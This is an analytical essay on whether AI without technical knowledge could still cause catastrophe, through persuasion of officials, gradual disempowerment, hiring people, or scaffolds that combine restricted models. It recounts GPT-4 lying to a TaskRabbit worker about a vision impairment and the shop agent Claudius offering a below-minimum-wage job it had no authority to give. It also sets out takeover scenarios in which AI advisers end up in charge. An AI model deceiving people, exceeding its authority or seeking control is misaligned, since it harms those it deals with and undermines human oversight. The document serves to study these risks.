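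A developer can limit what a system learns about people from its conversations by erasing its memory after each one and never training it on users' reactions. The system would then have to learn whatever it could within a single conversation. This limit is much harder to enforce if the system has tools. A system that can search the web can read about psychology and regulators in a few minutes, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that it would not need extra training to use what it found. A system that can save files can keep notes for its next session.

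Even an ordinary request can give the system information about people that a large archive of drawings could not. If an engineer asks it to shorten a report because the safety board reads only the summary, she has told it that a board checks the design and doesn't read the full report.

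## Manipulation and power without technical skill

Knowing which page of a report a safety board reads is strategic knowledge. A system with only strategic knowledge has a great deal of it but could not design what the report describes. According to the mirror claim, such a system therefore could not cause an autonomous catastrophe. The main argument against this claim is that the system would not have to design anything, because people have already built what a catastrophe would need.

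### The argument from existing technology

1. Weapons, armies and laboratories that already exist could harm a large part of humanity.
2. The people who control them know how to use them.
3. A system with enough strategic knowledge could lead those people to use them catastrophically, without any of them intending the full result.
4. A system can have that much strategic knowledge and almost no technical knowledge.

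Therefore a strategic-only system could cause an autonomous catastrophe.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for nuclear weapons, even though the RAND team doubted that a nuclear war could kill everyone. Premise 2 is almost obviously true, since armies train people for this and political leaders have always relied on those people. Adolf Hitler had no technical training, yet he did more than anyone to start the Second World War, which by common estimates killed at least 70 million people, about 3% of those alive at the time.

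Premise 3 is the weakest. It requires much more than persuading someone on a political question, and the influence has to hold against rivals, colleagues and chains of command. Its last clause is needed because an autonomous catastrophe is one that no human intended. If a system talked a dictator into wanting a billion deaths, the case would fall outside the definition, which is awkward because the idea came from the system. The clear cases are those in which each person intends something smaller. For example, one government might order a limited strike because it wrongly believes an attack is coming, the other might retaliate, and the exchange might kill far more people than either intended.

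### Shifting an opinion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion concerns opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the study compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, against 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

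People's views of famous politicians are harder to move. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100. That is still more than political advertising usually achieves.

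*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged text messages with either a model or a person, and the researchers did not tell them which. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

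| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

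The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims shifted opinion more, and the total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims.

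This is a problem for premise 4. Tailoring messages to the listener added little persuasive power, while supplying many factual claims added a lot. A strategic-only system would understand its listeners well, but on a technical subject it would have to invent its claims. Invented claims might work on the public, since participants in the 2026 experiments were mostly unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. They would be much less likely to work on an officer whose job is to read radar tracks.

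The effects also faded. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Getting someone to act

A changed opinion does not always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which models promoted real petitions. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

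The study found no evidence that the models and instructions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who did.

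The last of the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders measured charitable donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with a model or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Talking with the model increased donations by about 21 pence compared with a control group, and talking with a canvasser increased them by about 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

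### Moving an official to a grave act

None of these experiments involved an official deciding whether to start a war. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that AI may be more or less persuasive when more than a £1 donation is at stake, and that their participants had volunteered to talk with strangers. An official has advisers, training and a career to lose, so the measured effects probably overstate how much a model could sway one in a single conversation.

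Two of the findings are less reassuring. If officials resemble petition signers, a system could look for someone who already favours a strike and encourage them to act, rather than convert someone who opposes one. The effects faded after several months, but that is little protection when an act cannot be undone, because the persuasion has to last only until the order goes out.

Grave acts usually need several people, which makes them much harder to bring about. Suppose an order requires the consent of five officials who all oppose it at first. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI. If a system did as well with each official, which is a very generous assumption, and their decisions were independent, the probability that all five would agree would be 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. One refusal can be enough to prevent the act. In October 1962,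 during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American ships considered firing a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it.

The number of officials who must approve a dangerous action varies widely. In the United States, the president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, although officers have to carry out the order. Requiring several officials to agree is a weaker check if they all rely on the same source of information. If one AI system writes all their briefings, a single convincing false report could persuade the whole group.

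Vargiu and Nai point out that real political life is full of competing messages and that people can ignore any source they like. If both sides in a dispute use equally good models, much of the advantage may cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that influence could then pass to the companies that build the models and decide which positions the models will argue for. A misaligned model that both sides relied on could influence the outcome in a similar way without its makers knowing.

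Trust also takes time to earn. Conversations in the opinion experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a minister is unlikely to trust an adviser with major national decisions after so short a conversation. Hitler joined a tiny party in 1919, failed in an attempted coup in 1923 and became chancellor only in 1933. An AI adviser could build trust with thousands of officials at once, which no human politician can do. But advisers earn trust largely by being right, and in a defence or energy ministry that often means being right about technical matters. A system with only strategic knowledge would have to stick to subjects such as diplomacy and personnel, or pass on other people's technical advice.

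### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some people have taken power much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, described three of them in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts:

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault on the capital in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors.
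- **Francisco Pizarro** reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, in the middle of a civil war and a devastating plague. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting, captured him there and for months gave orders through him.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers, against opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

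Kokotajlo thinks technology was only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and expert training in how to use it, would have conquered Mexico. He suggests they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill that the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. He concludes that an AI takeover might look like a war between two human factions rather than a war between humans and robots. In that scenario, the faction with AI advisers wins, and the advisers then turn out to be in charge.

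The most common objection is that disease was the main cause of the conquests. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook chapter, smallpox mattered as much as military resources and strategy in the fall of the Aztec capital. One critic added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had already captured the emperor and found allies before smallpox struck, that it killed warriors on both sides, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He kept to his conclusion after reading several histories of the conquests. His reply makes it less likely that disease explains everything, but Afonso, the one who succeeded without it, took only ports, while Cortés and Pizarro took empires.

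The local allies fit the argument from existing technology better. Nearly all of the force that took the Aztec capital belonged to other people, and Cortés gained its use through diplomacy. But he exploited resentment that already existed. Historians count divisions inside the two American empires among the main causes of their defeat, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. A planner in a more united country would have had less resentment to exploit.

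Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he picked his cases to suit his thesis. He says he wrote about Cortés and Pizarro first, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and then found Afonso. That is a fair test of whether successes cluster, but it leaves out the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who was sent to arrest Cortés, had similar weapons and a larger force, but Cortés defeated him. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four survived. If expeditions like his were as typical as those like Cortés's, luck and local conditions explain more than Kokotajlo allows.

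Even on Kokotajlo's reading, the conquerors had both kinds of knowledge. They brought steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. A military historian who gives less weight to the guns has argued that steel, horses or disciplined formations would each alone have given almost any complex Old World farming society a military advantage in the Americas, probably an overwhelming one. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might need no new physical technologies, but his examples of what it might use instead include software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences and breaking into computers, all of which requires technical knowledge. His cases are evidence that a planner may not need a large technical lead, but they provide little evidence about a planner with no technical knowledge.

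### Handing over decisions step by step

People could also lose power without anyone manipulating them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition could cause this. Firms, governments and individuals would replace people with machines wherever the machines did the job better or more cheaply, including in decision-making, art and companionship. No AI system would have to seek power, and there would be no sudden jump in what AI can do.

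The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote, buy things and own things, and partly because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need staff and customers. When machines can do the work, institutions lose much of the second reason, and the first becomes easier to erode. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to speed up losses in others, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. They think the result could be effectively irreversible, and they count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe.

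Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, welcomes Kulveit and colleagues' attention to society but thinks their scenario is unlikely to unfold as described. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. He also argues that how people interpret AI will shape what happens, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists.

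A simple model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement is about. Let h be the share of important decisions that people make. Suppose that each year they hand over a tenth of those decisions to machines and take back a twentieth of the decisions that machines make. The share stops falling when the two flows are equal:

0.1h = 0.05(1 − h)

This gives h = 1/3, so people keep a third of the decisions. Jedlička objects to the assumption that people never take any back, which would make h fall towards zero. But their ability to take decisions back may depend on h, because people who no longer run firms or ministries have fewer ways to reverse anything. If the rate is 0.05h instead of 0.05, the two flows can never be equal while h is above zero, so h falls towards zero despite people's resistance. At a stronger rate of 0.2h, they would keep half of the decisions.

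Jedlička gives good reasons to expect some resistance, but he does not show that it would be strong or early enough. He says that future paths could branch, reverse or shift abruptly, and some of those paths could be worse. A violent struggle over AI, for example, could lead to the use of the weapons in premise 1. Kulveit and colleagues recommend regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence. These are forms of the feedback that Jedlička says they ignore, so their forecast is better read as a warning about what happens if people do too little.

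A system with only strategic knowledge could bring about gradual disempowerment only in part. It could take over work in management, politics, entertainment and companionship, but not in engineering or software. Replacing most human labour would take many systems that together have technical knowledge. None of those systems would need a plan, a hidden goal or much understanding of its own situation, so the scenario also weakens the claim that a catastrophe requires at least one system to have strategic knowledge.

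### Whether loss of control counts

If a catastrophe has to involve harm such as mass death, an AI could in principle cause one with strategic knowledge alone, because soldiers and engineers could take the technical steps, as they already do every day. The most plausible route is a war that escalates beyond what anyone intended. But there is little evidence that an AI could bring this about by persuasion alone. The experiments measured opinions, signatures and small sums of money, and the conquerors who got whole armies to act also had superior weapons.

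Gradual disempowerment can also end in mass death. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a pathway based on it in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Whether that happens would depend on how governments distribute what AI produces.

If permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe in itself, the strategic-only system has an easier task, because it does not have to lead anyone to a grave act. It can become the adviser people consult on appointments, budgets and disputes. The modest effects in the persuasion experiments matter more when a system has millions of conversations and can renew those effects before they fade. Each decision to rely on the system might be reasonable, and five officials are not much of a check on reliance that none of them has to approve.

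Making the loss permanent is harder. A system that cannot repair a power station or write a program depends on people who can, and they could stop work or switch it off. Human rulers depend on such people too, and some have kept power for decades by keeping them from acting together. The system would have to do the same indefinitely, or get the technical skills it lacked from someone else.

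## Hiring people and buying services to fill the gap

An AI system that cannot repair a power station could pay someone who can to do it. Company directors routinely hire people to do work they could not do themselves. If an AI system can buy skills as easily, its budget matters more than the knowledge its developers leave out.

### What a buyer has to know

Buying a skill takes five steps: getting money, finding a supplier, describing the work, checking the result and using it. In the table, the strategic-only system is trying to get a backup generator for the building that houses its computers.

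| Step | How the strategic-only system might manage it | Knowledge it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Get money | It persuades the building's owner that power cuts are losing him tenants | Strategic |
| Find a supplier | It compares contractors' references and asks their former customers | Strategic |
| Describe the work | It asks for two days of power without the mains and lets the contractor work out the size | Strategic, plus the contractor's technical knowledge |
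| Check the result | It has someone switch off the mains to see whether the computers keep running | Almost none |
| Use it | It pays the contractor to maintain the generator | Strategic |

The system can hire a contractor to keep its computers powered without learning how a generator works. The contractor turns a plain request into a specification, and anyone can check whether the computers stay on without technical knowledge.

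The technical-only system could design the generator itself. But suppose the city won't allow one until the neighbours have had a chance to object. To hire someone to win them over, the system would have to know that neighbours have opinions, that those opinions can stop a project, and that some people make a living by changing them. Someone who knows no engineering still knows that engineers exist, but a system that knows almost nothing about people may not know that it needs help.

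Hiring is a strategic skill, so a system with only strategic knowledge has the skill to look for technical help, but one with only technical knowledge lacks the skill to look for strategic help.

### Filling in an order form

This asymmetry is weaker for purchases that involve no conversation. With a payment account and an online catalogue, the technical-only system can order a steel plate by entering a grade, a thickness and an address, without any idea of what a seller is. The people who built the shop did the strategic work in advance when they standardised the product, fixed the price and wrote the returns policy. The technical-only system can also judge the delivered plate better than the strategic-only system could.

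*FrontierML*, a test described in *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026), comes close to this situation. AI agents receive $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing power and data for each of 21 machine-learning tasks, and the stronger agents reliably turn more money into better results. The agents are general-purpose models that know plenty about people, but spending the money well seems to depend mostly on technical judgement.

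The technical-only system might even buy strategic help this way. If a form has a box for a permit number, the system could treat the empty box as a technical problem, search the catalogue for permit numbers and find a consultancy that obtains them for a fixed fee, without knowing what an official is. This works only for obstacles that already appear as a box on a form. If residents start to suspect that the generator is making them ill, the system will not learn of it from a form.

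### The 2023 GPT-4 test

The best-known case of an AI system enlisting a person comes from a safety test that researchers ran before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (which later became METR), describes the exchange in detail. The researchers did more of the work than most retellings suggest.

They told the model in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, and instructed it to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a login for TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, along with a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance. The model had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it and reported what appeared on the screen.

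The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account in about 15 minutes. Logging in then required another CAPTCHA. The model planned to pass it to a copy of itself, which would not have helped. The researcher deleted that reasoning and added a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should make up an excuse and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker sent the answers, but the login timed out before the model was ready to submit them, and the researcher ended the run.

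GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, which is good evidence that it could choose words for their effect on a particular person. The episode is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could hire someone, because the researchers supplied the money, the marketplace and the idea of hiring, and they fixed the plan when it went wrong. ARC Evals explained that it allowed this help to explore abilities just beyond what models could do at the time, and it stopped doing so in later work.

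### Agents that run shops

Later agents have done much more of the sequence on their own. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Anthropic found that it was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but made too many mistakes to run the shop. In a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop had newer models, better tools and set procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

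Anthropic kept Claudius away from the payment system so that a person would check each purchase. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a staff member as its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. It also nearly agreed to a fixed price for a large quantity of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. A second agent, which Anthropic had installed as chief executive to supervise Claudius, was enthusiastic about the onion deal. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so the supervisor was a weak check on Claudius's decisions.

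These were failures of strategic knowledge, in models that had read a vast amount about wages, contracts and law. Models can evidently have such knowledge without applying it at the right moment. Agents do better at simple trades. In another experiment at Anthropic, agents bought and sold belongings for staff members, with nobody intervening or approving deals once trading began.

In 2026, Andon Labs launched Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. The lab gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna advertised for staff and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each. SFist (2026) reports that it hired two people without telling them up front that their only boss would be an AI.

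Managing them proved harder. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it and let the lateness continue for months. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lab finally asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Andon Labs called its account "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026) reports that the shop's balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months.

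An agent at the lab's café in Stockholm had trouble with a different step, describing what it needed. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. These mistakes did little harm because the staff were in the kitchen and knew what the food was for. A supplier who sees only an order for 120 eggs has no reason to question it.

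### A marketplace for agents

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that can hire people gains all their physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and meeting others in person. That is right, but the first counts suggest that agents have rarely used the site this way.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on one day that February. About a third of them (99) came through software channels, which people can also use. The median pay was $25 per worker. The tasks had drawn more than 50,000 applications, but only 37 tasks were marked "completed". Nearly all the listings, including all 99 from software channels, were labeled "human", so workers could not reliably tell who or what was hiring them.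 They also saw only the task, not its purpose.

iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* reports a later analysis of 779 offers, 72 of which were labelled as posted by an AI agent. Nobody could verify the labels. The founder said that the people who run agents usually write the posts, and none of four workers who spoke to *El País* had received a job from an AI. An artist hired one man, for $70, to stand in a Budapest square with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, judged the site's success symbolic for now.

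### Aum Shinrikyo and tacit knowledge

Money and staff do not guarantee skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) studied the cult's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult had thousands of followers, ample funds, scientists among its recruits and leaders who were skilled at winning people over, but its attempt to make biological weapons failed.

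The cult is a useful case because it had already managed the hiring, though it intended mass murder and so is not a model of an autonomous catastrophe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that, at the launch of the study, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, attributed the failure partly to the need for a "hands-on feel" for laboratory work. He thought a trained person could get further in chemistry by following a recipe. The same leaders paid for both programmes, so poor management alone is less likely to explain the difference. But this is a single group, and NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes in its review that the evidence comes largely from interviews with former members, some of them on death row.

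The hands-on feel that Danzig meant is tacit knowledge. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of them had succeeded from published articles alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and even those people did not always know which details mattered.

A buyer who lacks a skill can hire someone who has it. The United States did this on an enormous scale when it built the atomic bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, was an engineer, not a physicist, and he relied on scientists whose work he could not have done. But he had a government's money and authority, many of the world's best physicists wanted the project to succeed, and the scientists who fitted the pieces together knew what they were making. A buyer without those advantages has to work out which of several confident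 applicants can do the job.

That is hard for someone who does not understand the work. Suppose that a project needs ten parts and that each part a supplier delivers has a 70% chance of being sound, independently of the others. A buyer who can test the parts reorders only the bad ones and needs about

10 / 0.7 ≈ 14 orders

A buyer who can only see whether the finished product works has to reorder all ten after each failure. All ten are sound in about 2.8% of attempts (0.7¹⁰), so this buyer needs about 35 attempts on average, or roughly 350 orders.

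The strategic-only system could hire an inspector to test each part, but then it would have to judge the inspector. References help with that when many customers have bought the same service, but they help little with a new service that has no former customers. Economists use the term "credence goods" for services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards, such as a repair that may not have been necessary. A system that understands people may notice that a supplier is bluffing, but it won't notice when a supplier is sincerely wrong.

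### Where buyers must show who they are

Suppliers also check their customers. Banks in most countries must establish who owns an account. Exporters of equipment with military uses must find out who will use it and for what. Many companies that make DNA to order screen both the order and the customer, although in many countries the law doesn't require it. Landlords, tax offices and licensing authorities want a person or a company that can sign a document and answer for it in court, and the law does not generally treat an AI system as either.

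In the experiments, people filled this gap. At Andon Market, they signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with, and Andon Labs legally employs the staff. In the GPT-4 test, the researchers provided the account and the card. The experiments therefore show how well a model can shop and hire once somebody has given it money and a legal identity, but they provide little evidence about whether it could obtain either by itself.

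When a company lets an agent do its buying, the agent openly and lawfully uses the company's identity. A bank or supplier then checks the company, which may be respectable, and learns nothing about the agent's goals. Small purchases often involve no such check. Mehta and Deshkumar found no screening of tasks on RentAHuman, even though they tested seven simple rules that flagged 52 suspicious listings with only one false alarm.

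### When bought skill is enough

A system can buy skills it lacks when many suppliers offer them, it can tell whether the work succeeded, and a failure does little harm. Repairing power stations, maintaining computers and writing ordinary software largely meet these conditions. If a system with only strategic knowledge had become the adviser everyone relied on, it could therefore keep its machines running as governments do, by making sure engineers were paid. This considerably weakens the mirror claim if permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe.

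Buying something is much harder when nobody has made it before, it depends on the manual skill of a few specialists, and no one can safely test it at full scale. A strategic-only system trying to obtain a new self-propagating agent would face the difficulties that defeated Aum, and its hired specialists, unlike Aum's, would probably ask what the work was for. The mirror claim is stronger here, except for products that specialists believe to be harmless. A system running a chemicals company could pay for a new coolant and hurry it to market without knowing any more chemistry than its customers do. If the coolant turned out to be as dangerous as Crutzen feared bromine compounds might have been, other people would have made all the technical mistakes.

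A system with only technical knowledge gains less from money. It can order materials, computing time and perhaps laboratory work through a form, and it can judge what it receives. It would stall at an objection not covered by any form, unless a supplier who wanted the sale explained the objection and offered to deal with it.

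## Joining separately restricted systems

The missing skill can also come from another AI system. Suppose one company keeps knowledge of people out of its chemistry model, and another sells a chatbot that understands people but knows almost no chemistry. Each might be unable to cause a catastrophe alone. But if a third company links the two with a short program, premise 4 (that nobody and nothing else takes the missing steps) no longer holds for either.

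### How a scaffold connects models

The linking program is a scaffold. A typical one joins a planning model, usually a general language model, to specialised tools, which may be databases, simulation programs or other AI models. *AutoBinder Agent* (2026) describes one for protein design, in which a language model turns a scientist's request into a series of calls to design programs. The process is roughly as follows:

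1. The scaffold gives the planning model a goal and a description of each tool, including the inputs it accepts.
2. The planning model divides the goal into steps and picks a tool for the next one.
3. It writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The scaffold checks the format, runs the tool and adds the answer to the text that the planning model reads.
5. The planning model, or another model acting as a reviewer, checks the answer. It then repeats the step, changes the plan or moves on.

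*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that held more than 2,700 scientific tools by July 2026. In one example, a user asks for the sequence of a well-known human protein in one sentence, and a single call returns all 393 amino acids. In another, a user supplies data on airway cells and asks for a comparison of steroid-treated and untreated cells, and the tools find 4,028 genes whose activity differs. The user has to know that this comparison is worth making, but not how to calculate it.

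The planning model receives a science model's answers without acquiring its knowledge, and it can act on an answer that it doesn't understand. A system that joins the two models can therefore use what both of them know, even though each model still lacks the knowledge its makers meant to keep from it.

### A plan with ten steps

Suppose bringing a new water filter to market takes ten steps. Six are technical, such as choosing a material and predicting how long it will last. Four are strategic, such as persuading a city to try the filter. A technical model and a strategic model each succeed on their own kind of step with probability 0.9 and on the other kind with probability 0.05. The steps are independent, and all ten have to succeed.

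The technical model alone succeeds with probability

0.9⁶ × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0000033

or about 3 times in a million. The strategic model alone succeeds about once in 100 million attempts. If every step goes to the right model, the pair succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which is roughly 100,000 times the technical model's chance.

That figure assumes perfect sorting. If each step has only a probability c of going to the right model, the plan succeeds with probability

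(0.9c + 0.05(1 − c))¹⁰

| Chance that a step goes to the right model | Chance that the step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 47.5% | 0.06% |
| 80% | 73% | 4% |
| 95% | 85.75% | 21% |
| 100% | 90% | 35% |

The models are the same in every row, but the success rate in the last row is about 600 times that in the first. Nearly all of the pair's advantage depends on someone or something knowing which question to ask which model. That could be a person, the planning model, or a programmer who wrote the rules in advance.

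As with hiring, a strategic-only system would do this job better than a technical-only one, which would probably leave the strategic steps out of the plan. If the strategic-only system kept all the strategic steps and sent 80% of the technical ones to the right place, the plan would succeed about 10% of the time.

Checking can make up for poor sorting. Suppose the scaffold can tell when a step has failed and retries it once, choosing again where to send it. With 80% sorting, each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.27², or about 93%, and the whole plan succeeds about 47% of the time, more often than with perfect sorting and no retries. But retrying is easier at technical steps. The scaffold can rerun a simulation, while a city official who has turned down a clumsy proposal may not read another.

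### Combinations of models that are safe alone

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provided early experimental evidence that testing models one at a time can miss what they do together. Its experiments covered deliberate attempts to get harmful output, which often succeeded far more with a combination of models than with either model alone. The largest gain was on a task where a pair succeeded 43% of the time and the better of the two models succeeded about 3% of the time alone. Replacing either model with a stronger one generally raised the success rate.

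The result is only partly relevant to premise 4. A person intended the harm, and another AI model graded the results. The stronger model in each pair also failed alone because it refused to help, not because it lacked knowledge, so the pair combined one model's skill with the other's willingness. The experiment does show that each of two models can supply what the other lacks.

Two mathematical papers from 2026 describe how agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes capabilities with rules such as "A and B together give C". If C is forbidden, an agent with only A is safe, and so is an agent with only B, but together they can reach C. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two numbered families of agents, all safe alone, in which a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe only if their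 numbers match. With 1,000 agents in each family, 1,000 of the million possible pairs are unsafe, and testing agents individually cannot identify them.

These proofs rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that dangerous combinations are common. Spera, who works at a company that has applied for a patent on the method, grants that the example is deliberately minimal and the underlying mathematics is not new. He also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks included a step that needed several earlier results at once. This suggests rules of the form "A and B" are normal in work with several tools, though the tasks were ordinary. Anyone who considers a chemistry model safe because it lacks knowledge of people has particular reason to ask what happens when it works with a system that has that knowledge.

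Getting agents to divide work well is still difficult. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical model of teams that outperform every member although no member has both necessary skills. But it also notes that OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents on mathematical problems struggle to get them to coordinate productively, because training easily produces agents that all work separately. This difficulty may end without any change in the agents. In the theoretical model of *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), an operator can shift a group of agents into coordinated work just by improving how messages reach the right agent. Testing each agent separately would not detect the change, just as tests of the two models in the ten-step example would give the same results in every row of the table.

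### How well language models use scientific tools

Tests of real agents give some idea of which part of joining the systems is hard. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on a protein-design task, withholding its details because it could be misused. They split the task into eight steps, gave each model ten attempts at each step and counted only perfect scores as successes. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every step.

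The two best of the others, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, chose suitable tools in every attempt. They were much worse at deciding what the design should try to do, which they got right in 30% and 20% of attempts. Multiplying Gemini 3 Pro's success rates over the eight steps gives an estimate for the whole task:

1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027

That is about 3%, and it was the only model to succeed at least once at every step. The estimate is probably too high for an agent working unaided, since Cai and colleagues had installed the tools and supplied correct answers from earlier steps where a later step needed them. It also provides little evidence about newer models, several of which refused.

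Eleven human experts tried three parts of the test under time limits. They matched the best model at running a design program, averaging 0.86 out of 1. They scored lower than the two best models on planning the task (0.55 against 0.88) and on ranking finished designs (0.70 against at least 0.90).

In the ten-step example, the two best models sent the steps to the right tools. They failed mostly where they needed their own biological judgement to decide what to ask for. A system with only strategic knowledge would be worse off, since it could find the right tool from its description but would not know what a good request should contain.

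Other tests had similar results. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) measures how well language models design proteins from written instructions, and concludes that tools complement but don't replace a model's own design ability. Gao and colleagues gave agents questions that require searching biological databases.

| Test | Best or matched score without tools | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions, agent using Claude Opus 4.8 (Gao and colleagues) | 56.7% | 78.3% |
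| Database questions, agent using GPT-5.5 (Gao and colleagues) | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| Protein engineering (*VibeProteinBench*) | 56.7% | 65.0% |
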